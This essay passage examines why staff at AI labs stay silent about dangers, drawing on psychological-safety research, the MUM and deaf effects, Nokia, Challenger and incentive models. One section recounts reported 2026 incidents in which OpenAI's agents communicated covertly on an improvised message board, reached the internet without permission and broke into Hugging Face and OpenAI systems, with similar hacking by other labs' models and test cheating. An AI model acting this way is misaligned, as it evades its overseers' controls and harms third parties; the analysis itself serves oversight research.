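Frazier and colleagues later pooled 136 samples from many industries and countries, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The correlation between psychological safety and information sharing was 0.52 for individuals and 0.50 for groups. The correlation with speaking up with suggestions or concerns, which researchers call "voice", was 0.31, based on eight samples with 4,758 people. All three correlations are adjusted for the imprecision of questionnaires.

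Voice, or how much people speak up, is the outcome closest to a risk report. Its correlation with psychological safety is a modest 0.31, so differences in psychological safety are associated with about a tenth of the variation in voice (0.31 squared is about 0.1). Voice also includes suggestions for a better meeting schedule, so this correlation may be a poor guide to whether people report dangers. But a small average effect could still matter a great deal in a lab where only two or three people know about a problem.

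The correlations sometimes depended on how researchers collected the data. The correlation between psychological safety and good relations with leaders was 0.45 when one person rated both, and 0.29 when the ratings came from different people. For satisfaction at work, it fell from 0.54 to 0.25 when researchers measured the two at different times. The biggest drop was for individual performance, from 0.40 on subjective ratings to 0.07 on objective measures. Frazier and colleagues found no clear difference in 24 of the 33 comparisons of this kind at the individual level. Still, questionnaires are a poor way to measure whether people disclose a danger that their boss would rather not hear about, which is the outcome that matters here, because someone who hides things at work may also be reluctant to admit it on a form.

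Psych Safety's *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* summarises a review by Liu and colleagues of 217 studies with data from about half a million people. The reviewers rated Edmondson's scale the least rigorous of five, though it was the most popular, used in 130 of the studies. People answered its items consistently enough, but the reviewers found very little evidence on whether scores stay stable over time or predict the behaviour they should.

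Hirsch, in *What Is Psychological Safety*, points out that most of the studies Frazier and colleagues pooled were cross-sectional. They measured everything at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether feeling safe or speaking up came first. People on a safe team may speak up more, but they may also come to feel safe after speaking up and suffering nothing for it. The second possibility would weaken the direct evidence for premise 3, but it would support premise 2, because it means employees form their expectations by watching what happens after someone speaks.

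Personality could also lead people both to feel safe and to speak up. Frazier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between psychological safety and a proactive personality, the disposition to take charge and fix things without waiting for permission. Proactive people might feel safe and speak up under almost any boss. But personality is unlikely to be the full explanation, because it does not easily explain why teams in the same company differ so much, unless managers hire people like themselves. It seems safe to conclude that fear and silence go together, and fear probably causes some of the silence. We cannot tell from these studies how much reporting would fall if a lab demoted the head of a failed training run.

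### Bad news that is nobody's fault

In laboratory experiments, people are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they did not cause it, and recipients tend to like the messenger less. This is one reason an evaluator who has not failed at anything might still expect trouble for reporting bad news.

Rosen and Tesser (1970), in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, arranged for students to learn that another participant should phone home. Some heard that good news was waiting, and others that it was bad. When the other participant arrived, students who knew the news was good were more likely to say so, while those who knew it was bad tended to pass on only part of the message. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from keeping mum about undesirable messages.

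The result is useful because the students had so little to lose. They were not responsible for the news, they had no career at stake, and the other participant was a stranger. So some softening may happen in any organisation, even one whose leaders never punish anybody. That weakens the case against punishment in one respect, since some bad news would also fail to reach the leaders of a lab that doesn't punish people. But if people hesitate even when they have little to lose, the prospect of losing a project is unlikely to make them more forthcoming. The students' partial messages also resemble the selective reporting that would be hardest to spot in a lab, where a tester mentions a problem but leaves out how bad it was.

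John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, studied how people react to those who bring them bad news. In one of their experiments, participants learned the result of a random draw from someone who had no control over it. Losers liked that person less than winners did. The dislike did not extend to a bystander. It was stronger when the bad news was unexpected and weaker when participants knew that the messenger wished them well. People who disliked the messenger also tended to suspect the messenger of bad motives.

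These experiments support part of premise 2. If recipients resent innocent messengers, an evaluator can reasonably expect some backlash for reporting a danger. The finding about surprise is a particular problem for safety work, because unexpected dangers are the most valuable to hear about. Given the finding about motives, product staff will probably take a bad result worse if they think safety researchers want to slow the company down than if they think the researchers want the launch to succeed.

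The experiments make the direction of cause clear because the researchers changed one thing and watched what happened. But briefly disliking a stranger over a small prize is much less serious than ending a colleague's career, and most managers have had practice at hearing bad news. Neither paper shows that seeing someone punished for a failure makes bystanders expect punishment for a report. They show only that the two kinds of punishment are easy to confuse, even for the people imposing them.

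### Job insecurity and unreported accidents

Research on workplace accidents comes closer to showing what happens when companies threaten jobs. Tahira Probst, a psychologist who studies job insecurity, and her colleagues investigate why injured workers keep quiet by asking employees how many accidents they have had and how many they reported. In *Accident Under-Reporting Among Employees*, Probst and Estrada (2010) surveyed workers in industries with above-average injury risks and found that they had left more accidents unreported than they had reported. The gap was larger where employees thought the company cared less about safety, or where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently.

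Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013), in *The Relationship Between Job Insecurity and Accident Under-Reporting*, compared workers in the United States and Italy. In both countries, people who were more worried about losing their jobs were more likely to leave accidents unreported, apparently in part because they expected reporting to have worse consequences for them. Premises 2 and 3 describe a similar chain, in which a general threat changes what people expect to happen if they report, and that expectation keeps them silent. The study also suggests that layoffs unrelated to any failure, such as Meta's February 2025 cuts of supposed low performers, could suppress reports.

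These numbers all rely on workers' memories, and a worker who is unhappy with an employer may remember more grievances of every kind. An earlier study, *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008), avoids this problem by comparing construction contractors' official injury logs with the records of a medical insurance programme that covered the same workers. Many of the injuries in the insurance records were missing from the logs, and more were missing at contractors whose employees rated the safety climate as poor.

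That is good evidence of hidden injuries, but the workers may not have hidden them. They had sought treatment, so somebody knew they were hurt. Managers who wanted a clean record may have left the injuries out of the log. An AI lab could lose information at the same point, after a tester has told a manager and before the manager tells anyone else. A survey that asked only the testers would miss this loss.

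Accidents differ from AI test results in other ways. An injured worker may keep quiet to avoid paperwork or a drug test, and most injuries do not threaten a product. An odd test result is also often more ambiguous than a broken finger, which gives a nervous researcher a respectable reason to say nothing until someone has rerun the test.

### Fear at Nokia

Vuori and Huy (2016) studied the workplace that most resembles a frontier lab, a technology company falling behind its competitors. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, they interviewed top managers, middle managers and engineers at Nokia, along with outside experts, about the years from 2005 to 2010. Nokia was the world's biggest maker of mobile phones at the start of that period, but by the end the iPhone and Android phones had overtaken it technically.

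Vuori and Huy found fear at two levels of the company. Top managers feared competitors and investors' reaction to weak results. They pressed middle managers to deliver new phones quickly, but did not fully share how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers feared the top managers and feared losing out to their peers. Interviewees remembered leaders who shouted at people, and threats of demotion or dismissal.

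Nokia's operating system, Symbian, was badly behind the iPhone's, and improving it would take far longer than the leaders wanted. Middle managers who knew this stayed quiet or gave optimistic answers. The top managers, few of whom had a deep background in software, came to overestimate what the company could do. According to Vuori and Huy, Nokia then put too much effort into releasing new phones and too little into building a better operating system.

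This bears on premise 2. Seeing how leaders treated people who brought bad news was enough to frighten managers at Nokia, who did not need to see a colleague demoted for a failed project. The study also shows that leaders who were afraid of Apple frightened their own staff, and so found out less about how far behind Apple they were. Frontier labs compete at least as hard, and LeCun's account of Zuckerberg pushing GenAI to work faster after rivals pulled ahead describes a leader passing competitive pressure on to staff in the same way. It is less clear that Meta's leaders found out less as a result, because at least some of the bad news about Behemoth seems to have reached them.

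The Nokia study is much weaker evidence of cause than a laboratory experiment. People gave their accounts after they knew how the period had ended, and a middle manager whose product failed has an obvious reason to say that the bosses would not listen. The study had no comparison company, and Nokia might have lost even with calm leaders, because Symbian was old and Apple had a head start on software. The description of who was afraid of whom is the most believable part, because it came from people on both sides of the relationship.

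Leaders of AI labs also have some protection that Nokia's lacked. Many have trained models themselves, and they can read benchmark scores without asking a middle manager. That helps most with the kind of information Nokia's managers hid, that a product was late and not good enough, and less with a danger that no standard test covers. Nokia's managers weren't hiding a threat to the public, so the case shows that frightened staff conceal failed projects but not whether they would also conceal a danger.

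### Do well-paid researchers have less to fear?

The studies of accidents and job insecurity may overstate how scared AI researchers are, if fear depends on what people stand to lose. A construction worker who loses a job may be unable to pay the rent, while a researcher at a frontier lab earns far more and can probably get an offer from a competitor. This objection is reasonable, and none of the studies described here tests it.

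High pay can also make people more cautious. Much of it comes as equity that vests over time, meaning that employees own the shares only if they stay until a certain date. A researcher dismissed a few weeks before that date could lose a fortune. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

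Coxon's case shows that some people will give up the money, but he had already left when he spoke. Saxe, Blankevoort and LeCun had all left Meta, or were leaving, when they criticised it. We would hear mostly from people who have left whether or not those who remain are afraid to speak, because people who leave over a disagreement have more to complain about than those who stay, and staff who raise a concern internally would not normally tell the press.

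Researchers can also lose more than money. Someone who wants to work on the most capable models has very few possible employers, and may care more about access to computing power or the next big project than about salary. An offer from another company does not help much if its managers have heard that the applicant is difficult. The consequences in Edmondson's definition, such as looking incompetent or being shut out by colleagues, do not shrink as pay rises, and may grow among people whose standing depends on being right. On balance, good outside options probably make AI researchers less afraid of dismissal than most workers are, but there is less reason to think the same is true of smaller penalties.

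### Surveys of AI workers

The most direct way to answer this question is to ask the researchers, and a survey in October 2026 seemed to do so. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had at some point kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and that 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

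The 82% figure comes from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, and should not carry much weight. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it would count someone who once sat through an exaggerated sales presentation without objecting. People who kept quiet in a meeting might also have told their manager afterwards. "AI workers" is a far wider group than employees of frontier labs. To draw conclusions about the labs, we would need to know how many people answered, how the agency found them and how many of them worked at a frontier lab.

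If fear of blacklisting really is as common a reason as fear of losing equity, an outside job offer protects people less than it seems to, because blacklisting would follow them to the next employer. But the evidence for this comes from the same unknown sample.

Other surveys are only indirectly relevant. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports research by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation. Those employees use AI tools at work but do not build them. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covers a report commissioned by the US government that found serious concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies. That finding does not show whether the workers kept quiet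 about their concerns, and it is now more than two years old.

The most useful evidence from insiders so far comes from interviews. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, says that many current and former employees of frontier labs did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting systems. One of them said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". Of these problems, only the lack of trust has much to do with fear. Employees who do not know where to send a concern may stay silent even at a lab where nobody has suffered for speaking up, and others may stay silent because they think a report would change nothing.

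The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, is running a better survey, which it developed with Coventry University and the university's ethics board approved. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about what concerns they could raise, what stops them, which channels exist and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. To keep out impostors without collecting names, AIWI includes questions about small details that only insiders would know. It intends to publish a report, but no results seem to be public yet.

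Even if many staff responded, the survey would leave some doubt about how common silence is. Staff with a grievance may be keener than others to answer a whistleblowing organisation, and the most frightened may not risk opening the link. Respondents can also choose not to name their lab, and AIWI says it does not compare companies, so the survey is unlikely to show whether people report less at labs that have punished failure.

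## Fear, futility and unrecognised warnings: three causes of silence

A lab's leaders can miss a danger even when nobody is afraid to tell them. Some employees say nothing because they think their managers will ignore them, and others because they haven't realised that what they saw matters. The best-documented case at a frontier lab is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June, but the public record suggests that they underestimated those signs. Nothing published so far shows that fear of punishment kept anyone quiet. In a separate episode, two employees warned OpenAI's executives, who continued anyway.

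Leaders can know too little about risk even in a lab where nobody has ever been punished for a failure. A danger that leaders missed is therefore weak evidence that a lab punishes people, unless we also know why the information didn't reach them.

### Afraid, resigned or unaware

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about concerns they had kept from their bosses. 85% remembered feeling unable to raise something important at least once. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, for instance by seeing them as complainers. Roughly a quarter said speaking up would have changed nothing, and about as many mentioned retaliation or punishment. People could give several reasons, so the groups overlap.

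With only 40 interviews, the exact shares don't mean much, but the study shows that *silence from futility* is common. It differs from *silence from fear* because someone who expects no response may still feel safe speaking up.

Interviews like these cannot detect a warning that nobody recognised, because people can only remember holding back a concern if they had one. For the same reason, surveys of AI workers cannot count the people who saw something dangerous and thought it was a glitch.

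Fear also doesn't require a boss who punishes people. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted and rarely test. They identified five:

- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should never go over your boss's head.
- You should never embarrass the boss in front of others.
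- Speaking up damages your career.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to keep quiet, even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for other known influences on silence. People can bring such beliefs from an earlier job or from school, and someone who never speaks up won't find out whether they are true of the current boss. A survey that found widespread fear at a lab would therefore not prove that its leaders had punished anyone. Detert and Edmondson's earlier article, *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007), drew on interviews at a large technology company. It described staff passing on stories about colleagues who had spoken out publicly and then disappeared from the company, which frightened people whether or not the stories were accurate.

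The belief that people need solid data before they raise a concern is a particular problem when a test result is ambiguous, because a researcher who waits for proof may not speak up until the harm has happened.

### How to tell the causes apart

Suppose an evaluator at a lab notices that a model behaves differently whenever it seems to detect that it is not being monitored. The evaluator does not tell the head of safety, and the lab releases the model.

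If the evaluator was afraid, we might find that they had told a trusted friend, or had described the problem more bluntly in an early draft of the test report than in the final one. They would probably have used an anonymous reporting line if they trusted it. If they expected managers to ignore the report, an anonymous line would have been of little use to them. We might instead find that nobody had answered their earlier reports, and they might have talked freely to anyone who asked and seemed able to act.

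An evaluator who missed the significance of an observation would have had no reason to hide it. They might have mentioned it in an ordinary log or chat message, and would be surprised to learn later what it meant.

What people wrote at the time is a better guide to why they stayed silent than what they say afterwards. Someone who was frightened can safely say "I didn't realise it was important", and the answer is comfortable for the company because it doesn't imply that anyone was a bully. After a disaster, "they wouldn't have listened anyway" may be just as convenient for someone who never tried to warn anyone.

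A lab could learn more about why staff stay silent by changing one thing at a time. If reports increased after it introduced a trusted anonymous channel, fear had probably been suppressing some of them. If they increased after managers began telling staff what had happened to earlier reports, that would suggest staff had thought reporting was futile. An increase after training on which odd behaviours to look for would suggest that people had been missing the signs. No frontier lab seems to have published such a comparison. The results would need careful interpretation because, as in Edmondson's hospital study, a rise in reports might mean that there was more to report.

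### Managers who hear a warning and carry on

A warning can also fail after someone has delivered it. Researchers who study software projects call this the deaf effect, a counterpart to the MUM effect. *Blowing the Whistle on Troubled Software Projects* (Keil and Robey, 2001) drew on the experience of information systems auditors. Some had kept quiet about troubled projects, but others had reported the trouble and watched executives continue regardless. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), which summarises years of research, likewise warned that executives often ignore bad news when they receive it.

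Auditors are paid to find problems and usually do not report to the project's manager, so they have some of the protection that people recommend for safety evaluators. Because they were independent, their bad news reached the executives, but the executives did not act on it. This is awkward for the argument about punishment, which assumes that leaders would act on bad news if staff were not too frightened to pass it on.

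*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers were more likely to heed a warning from someone they considered credible. A safety researcher has expertise, but may also have a reputation for predicting disasters that did not happen. Executives who discount such a person may not be hostile. They hear many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and could never finish a model if they stopped for every one.

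### How people get used to warning signs

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals in the booster rockets failed in the cold, and all seven crew members died. Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals, which the design was not supposed to allow.

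Vaughan found that engineers analysed the damage after a flight, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. Each judgement became the starting point for the next, so damage that would once have alarmed everyone came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that nobody had hidden the problem, and that the people involved were mostly following the rules and believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly.

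Vaughan also explained why the signs looked less serious at the time than they do now. Some were mixed, because several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one. Others were weak, meaning their connection to a disaster was unclear, and some had become routine because they occurred so often. NASA and its contractors divided the work among many groups, so few people saw all the evidence. She called this structural secrecy, although it does not require anyone to keep a secret.

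The Challenger case does not fit neatly under one cause. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned his superiors in writing that a seal failure could kill people. The night before the launch, he and other engineers argued for a delay because of the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and his company's managers overruled them. Some people had stopped seeing the danger, while others saw it but could not persuade anyone. Boisjoly said that the company sidelined him after he gave evidence to the official inquiry, so that penalty could not have caused the disaster.

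### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

OpenAI had meant to isolate AI agents during training and testing, but in 2026 they communicated with one another, reached the internet without permission and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, describe what staff noticed and when.

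In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating without permission and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom it told. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff who responded traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, according to OpenAI's technical report.

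The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Responders found a serious breach in software that the agents shared. They took the software offline, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt it, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the importance of the communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But the people who had handled the alert on 27 June knew about the message board, and the team that had noticed something in May partly knew about it.

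The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Another internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its models were responsible. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

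OpenAI attributes the missed signals mainly to a failure of recognition and coordination. It says the wider implications were "not yet understood" in early July. In its technical report, OpenAI says this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also admits weaknesses in how staff passed early warnings upwards, and is writing clearer rules for doing so.

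This explanation is plausible. Security staff who find a compromised system will usually look for the vulnerability and close it, which is roughly what they did in July. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, might have asked why separate agents were cooperating at all. If the security staff treated the agents' messages as one more detail of a break-in, they could have done their job competently and still missed the larger problem.

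### Which cause fits?

In the June episode, the on-call staff investigated the alert, learned what was happening and gave their advice, so they were not silent. They may have been wrong, but fear of reporting does not explain a judgement they made openly as part of their job. Fear could still have influenced them if they thought they would get into trouble for stopping an important test for nothing, but no public account suggests that they thought this.

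Vaughan's idea of a routine signal fits June better. The evaluation measured how well models could hack, so staff expected to see attacks. OpenAI also describes cheating by models during tests as a familiar problem, usually through simple shortcuts. Responders could easily have treated this activity as an extreme version of something ordinary, but that is an inference from the setting, since OpenAI has not published their reasoning.

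The comparison with Challenger is limited. NASA's engineers approved damaged seals over several years and documented each decision. At OpenAI, only about six weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the July outage, and there is no evidence that the same people kept lowering their standards. The staff may have failed to recognise something new rather than gradually come to accept it.

The early July episode looks like structural secrecy. Some people at OpenAI had information that the incident's leaders lacked, and the public account does not explain why it didn't reach them. A responder might have written it in a ticket that nobody reread, or someone might have mentioned the message board without explaining why it mattered. Either would be an ordinary failure in a large company working quickly.

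The sighting in May is the hardest to assign a cause to. The team may have thought it was a curiosity, or may have reported it to a manager who did nothing. The team may also have been running the training in question. A report could then have interrupted its own work, which would have given it a motive to play the problem down, much as the builders of a broken safety filter might. We would need to see the team's messages from that time to choose between these possibilities.

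Some evidence against fear as a cause of silence comes from people who had little reason to flatter OpenAI. In their open letter after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn, Korbak and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the incident, wrote that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing AI development, which suggests that many were willing to put their names to a view about safety. But these were safety researchers describing their own experience, and the on-call security staff may have worked under different managers. They also praise the old culture to show what the dismissals had damaged, so they may make it sound better than it was.

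Other companies seem to have had similar surprises. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. If several labs with different managers were caught out, the novelty of the behaviour is a more likely cause than how one company treated its staff. Still, the labs may all have been under the same pressure to hurry. A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI argued that its fast-paced culture made failures more likely, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Haste could easily stop people from recognising a warning, because nobody has set aside time to follow up odd observations.

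Almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that accuses nobody. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate independently, but Forlini reported that their investigation covered only 7 to 13 July. It was not designed to explain why earlier sightings had not led to action. Employees might also be reluctant to tell their employer's own investigators that they had been afraid of it. The lack of evidence for fear is therefore less conclusive than it would be if outsiders had interviewed the May team in confidence. Failure to recognise the danger is still the best explanation of the public evidence, although nobody has ruled out punishment as a possible cause.

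### The employees who did warn executives

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the Times story.

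This was an example of the deaf effect, because the employees recognised a risk and were not too frightened or resigned to write about it, but executives did not act. The Times had seen the emails, so this is stronger evidence than recollections alone, although the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees.

Their concern also turned out to be justified. OpenAI later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning had not been running on the evaluations involved in the attack. It estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, that system is better than the one OpenAI had in the spring, and the two employees may have wanted a different kind of monitoring, so following their advice might not have prevented the attack.

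OpenAI disputes that it ignores warnings. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that it takes every security report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese-language summary of the Times story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve faster. None of this contradicts the emails, because a company can have working reporting channels even when the executives who receive the reports have already decided to meet a deadline.

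The warnings may also have been harder to recognise as well founded at the time. Newspapers write about the warning email that proved right, but executives at a company of OpenAI's size presumably receive many that prove wrong. To judge the executives fairly, we would need to know how often employees had raised similar alarms and how many of those were mistaken. But the reported reply was about the release schedule, and the published accounts do not show that the executives had considered the risk and found it small.

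Business Standard also reported that independent security researchers said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed employees' internal communications. OpenAI says it acts on such reports immediately. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said some staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These accounts suggest that OpenAI had a long-running problem with acting on security warnings, and that plenty of people were still willing to give them. According to 杨's summary of the Times story, Joshua Saxe, the former Meta security researcher, described OpenAI's security as what one would expect of a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its systems.

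### How ignored warnings lead to silence

Ignoring a warning can produce silence later, even if nobody punishes the person who gave it. A rough way to see this is to suppose that someone speaks up when:

chance that speaking changes something × value of the change > personal cost of speaking

Suppose an employee values preventing a harm at 100 points and thinks a warning has a 50% chance of working. They will speak up if they expect doing so to hurt them by less than 50 points. After executives dismiss two warnings, the employee lowers their estimate to 5%, and now stays quiet if speaking up would hurt them by more than 5 points. They are no more afraid than before, but an awkward meeting or a slightly worse relationship with a manager now outweighs the likely benefit.

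People do not actually calculate like this, and some would speak out of duty whatever the odds. But this calculation shows why asking whether fear or futility caused a silence can be misleading. An employee who says "it wasn't worth the trouble" may mean both. The calculation also implies that a lab with mild penalties could still have a serious problem with silence if its leaders have a record of ignoring warnings.

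Fear can also make warnings easier to ignore. If ten people see a problem and eight are afraid to mention it, executives hear from two. They may reasonably conclude that most staff are not worried, so they do nothing, and the other eight see that speaking up would have been pointless.

People whose warnings are ignored sometimes escalate instead of falling silent. They may go over their manager's head, contact an outside organisation or talk to a journalist, all of which are riskier than emailing their manager. The two OpenAI employees who spoke to the Times did so without authorisation. If a company fires someone for escalating, colleagues may remember only that a person with a safety concern lost their job. A company that ignores warnings can therefore end up making employees afraid to raise them, even if it has never punished anyone for an internal report.

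The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni could have had that effect on their colleagues, although there is no evidence that executives had ignored them first. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The story came out ten days after the Times article. An employee who read both might have concluded that warnings do not work and are dangerous to give, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

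The same employee had also seen OpenAI pause its largest planned training run over the summer, at considerable cost. The pause is evidence that executives act on danger, and it might persuade staff that reporting is worthwhile. But it came after the models had attacked another company, so staff could also have concluded that executives act only after an attack.

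## When reporting a failure pays: incentive models and experiments

Someone who knows about a failure can report it and accept the consequences, or keep quiet and risk worse ones if their leaders find out. Economists' models suggest that employers will get bad news early only if they treat people who report it better than people who hide it. Leaders who punish everyone linked to a failure make hiding it the safer choice. Experiments and a study of research funding indicate that people try fewer new ideas when failure threatens their pay or position. But none of those studies measured whether people concealed their failures, so they are better evidence about risk-taking than about reporting.

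### A rule for reporting

Call the penalty that a person expects for reporting a failure R. If they hide it, they expect a penalty L should leaders find out, and the chance of that is q. Hiding therefore costs qL on average, and someone who cares only about their own interests will report when:

R < qL

Suppose a person who hides a failure loses 10 points if leaders catch them (L), and the chance of being caught is 0.3 (q). Hiding loses them 3 points on average, so they report if the penalty for reporting is below 3. A penalty of 5 would keep them quiet, even though it is only half the penalty for being caught.

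Leaders who punish everyone linked to a failure, whether or not they reported it, make R equal to L. Meta's reorganisation after Llama 4 came close to this if Zuckerberg did sideline the whole of GenAI. With R equal to L, reporting carries a 10-point penalty, while hiding still carries an average penalty of 3. Because L is greater than qL whenever q is below 1, hiding is the better choice unless discovery is certain. Raising both penalties to 100 strengthens the incentive to hide, because the average penalty for hiding rises only to 30 and its advantage over reporting grows from 7 points to 70.

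Some failures are much more likely to be discovered than others. Everyone notices when a big model disappoints, so its builders have little to gain by hiding the failure. But if a model passed a safety test only because the test was weak, only the tester may ever know. With q at 0.05 and L at 10, the tester reports only if R is below 0.5. Leaders therefore need to be most lenient about the failures they are least likely to discover otherwise.

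Most people also care about what happens to others. If C is the value that someone places on the good their report would do, they report when:

R < qL + C

Even if leaders punish everyone linked to a failure, so that R and L are both 10, anyone whose C is above 7 will speak up. But C falls if leaders have a record of ignoring warnings, since a report then seems less likely to do any good.

A lighter penalty for people who report their own harmful acts need not encourage those acts, though leaders may worry that it will make everyone careless. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied this problem for laws that allow self-reporting, as some environmental and safety rules do. They set the penalty for a reported act equal to the average penalty the person would expect from hiding it, or very slightly lower. In the example above, that is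 just under 3 points. People then report, but the act is no more attractive than before, because they expect to lose about 3 points either way. The authority also saves money on detection, and people who report face a small, certain penalty instead of risking a larger one.

This works only if the people setting the penalty know roughly what q is, and leaders of an AI lab may not. It also matters less for a failed experiment run competently and in good faith, since leaders have no reason to deter such experiments.

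### What silence tells leaders

When staff report fewer of the problems they see, leaders should worry more about the systems nobody has reported. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems have a serious flaw and staff never raise false alarms. If staff report 90% of the flaws, 82 systems go unreported and 2 of them are flawed, so an unreported system has a 2.4% chance of a flaw. If staff report only 50% of the flaws, 90 systems go unreported and 10 of them are flawed, which raises the chance to 11.1%.

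In general, if staff report a share r of the flaws:

chance of a flaw, given silence = 0.2 × (1 − r) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − r) + 0.8]

It makes no difference to this calculation whether the staff who stay silent are afraid, resigned or unaware of the problem.

Leaders usually don't know r, and can easily draw the wrong conclusion when it changes. Suppose staff used to report 90% of flaws, but report only 50% after a round of demotions. The number of reports falls from 18 to 10. Leaders who still believe they hear about 90% of flaws will estimate that there were only 11 in total, so the demotions will appear to have made the lab safer. They will think about one flaw is hidden among the 90 unreported systems, a 1% chance for each, when the true figure is 11%.

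People make a similar mistake in the laboratory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which senders had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to receivers. Senders tended to disclose favourable information and withhold the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. In an earlier version of the paper, Jin, Luca and Martin found that receivers guessed better when they could see how often senders disclosed at each level of quality.

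Comparing staff reports with automated logs would give a lab's leaders similar information. They probably need it more than the participants did, because a receiver in the game knew that the sender had something to disclose, whereas the head of a lab may not know that anyone ran a particular test.

### Paying for early warnings

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) examines how an employer could offer staff better terms for reporting bad news. It opens with a line from the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who after a string of flops asked his staff to tell him what was wrong with him and his studio, "even if it means losing your job".

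In their model, an employer hires someone to run a project but cannot see how hard they work. Partway through, the employee privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. Hard work makes good prospects more likely. The employee then describes the prospects, truthfully or not, and the employer decides whether to cancel. If the project continues, everyone eventually sees whether it made or lost money.

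The best contract pays most for a success, less for an early warning that leads to cancellation, and least for a failure that came without warning. Suppose success earns a bonus of 100 and an unannounced failure earns nothing. An employee who gives the project a 40% chance expects to earn 40 by keeping quiet, so the employer has to offer at least 40 for a warning. An employee who gives it a 70% chance would turn that offer down. But if the employer offered 90, employees would give up on any project they thought had less than a 90% chance of success.

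Rewarding bad news does not in itself make people lazy, according to Levitt and Snyder. The difficulty arises when the employer acts on the news. Once a project has been stopped, nobody can find out whether it would have succeeded, and the employer loses its main evidence of how hard the employee worked. Some invented numbers show the effect on pay:

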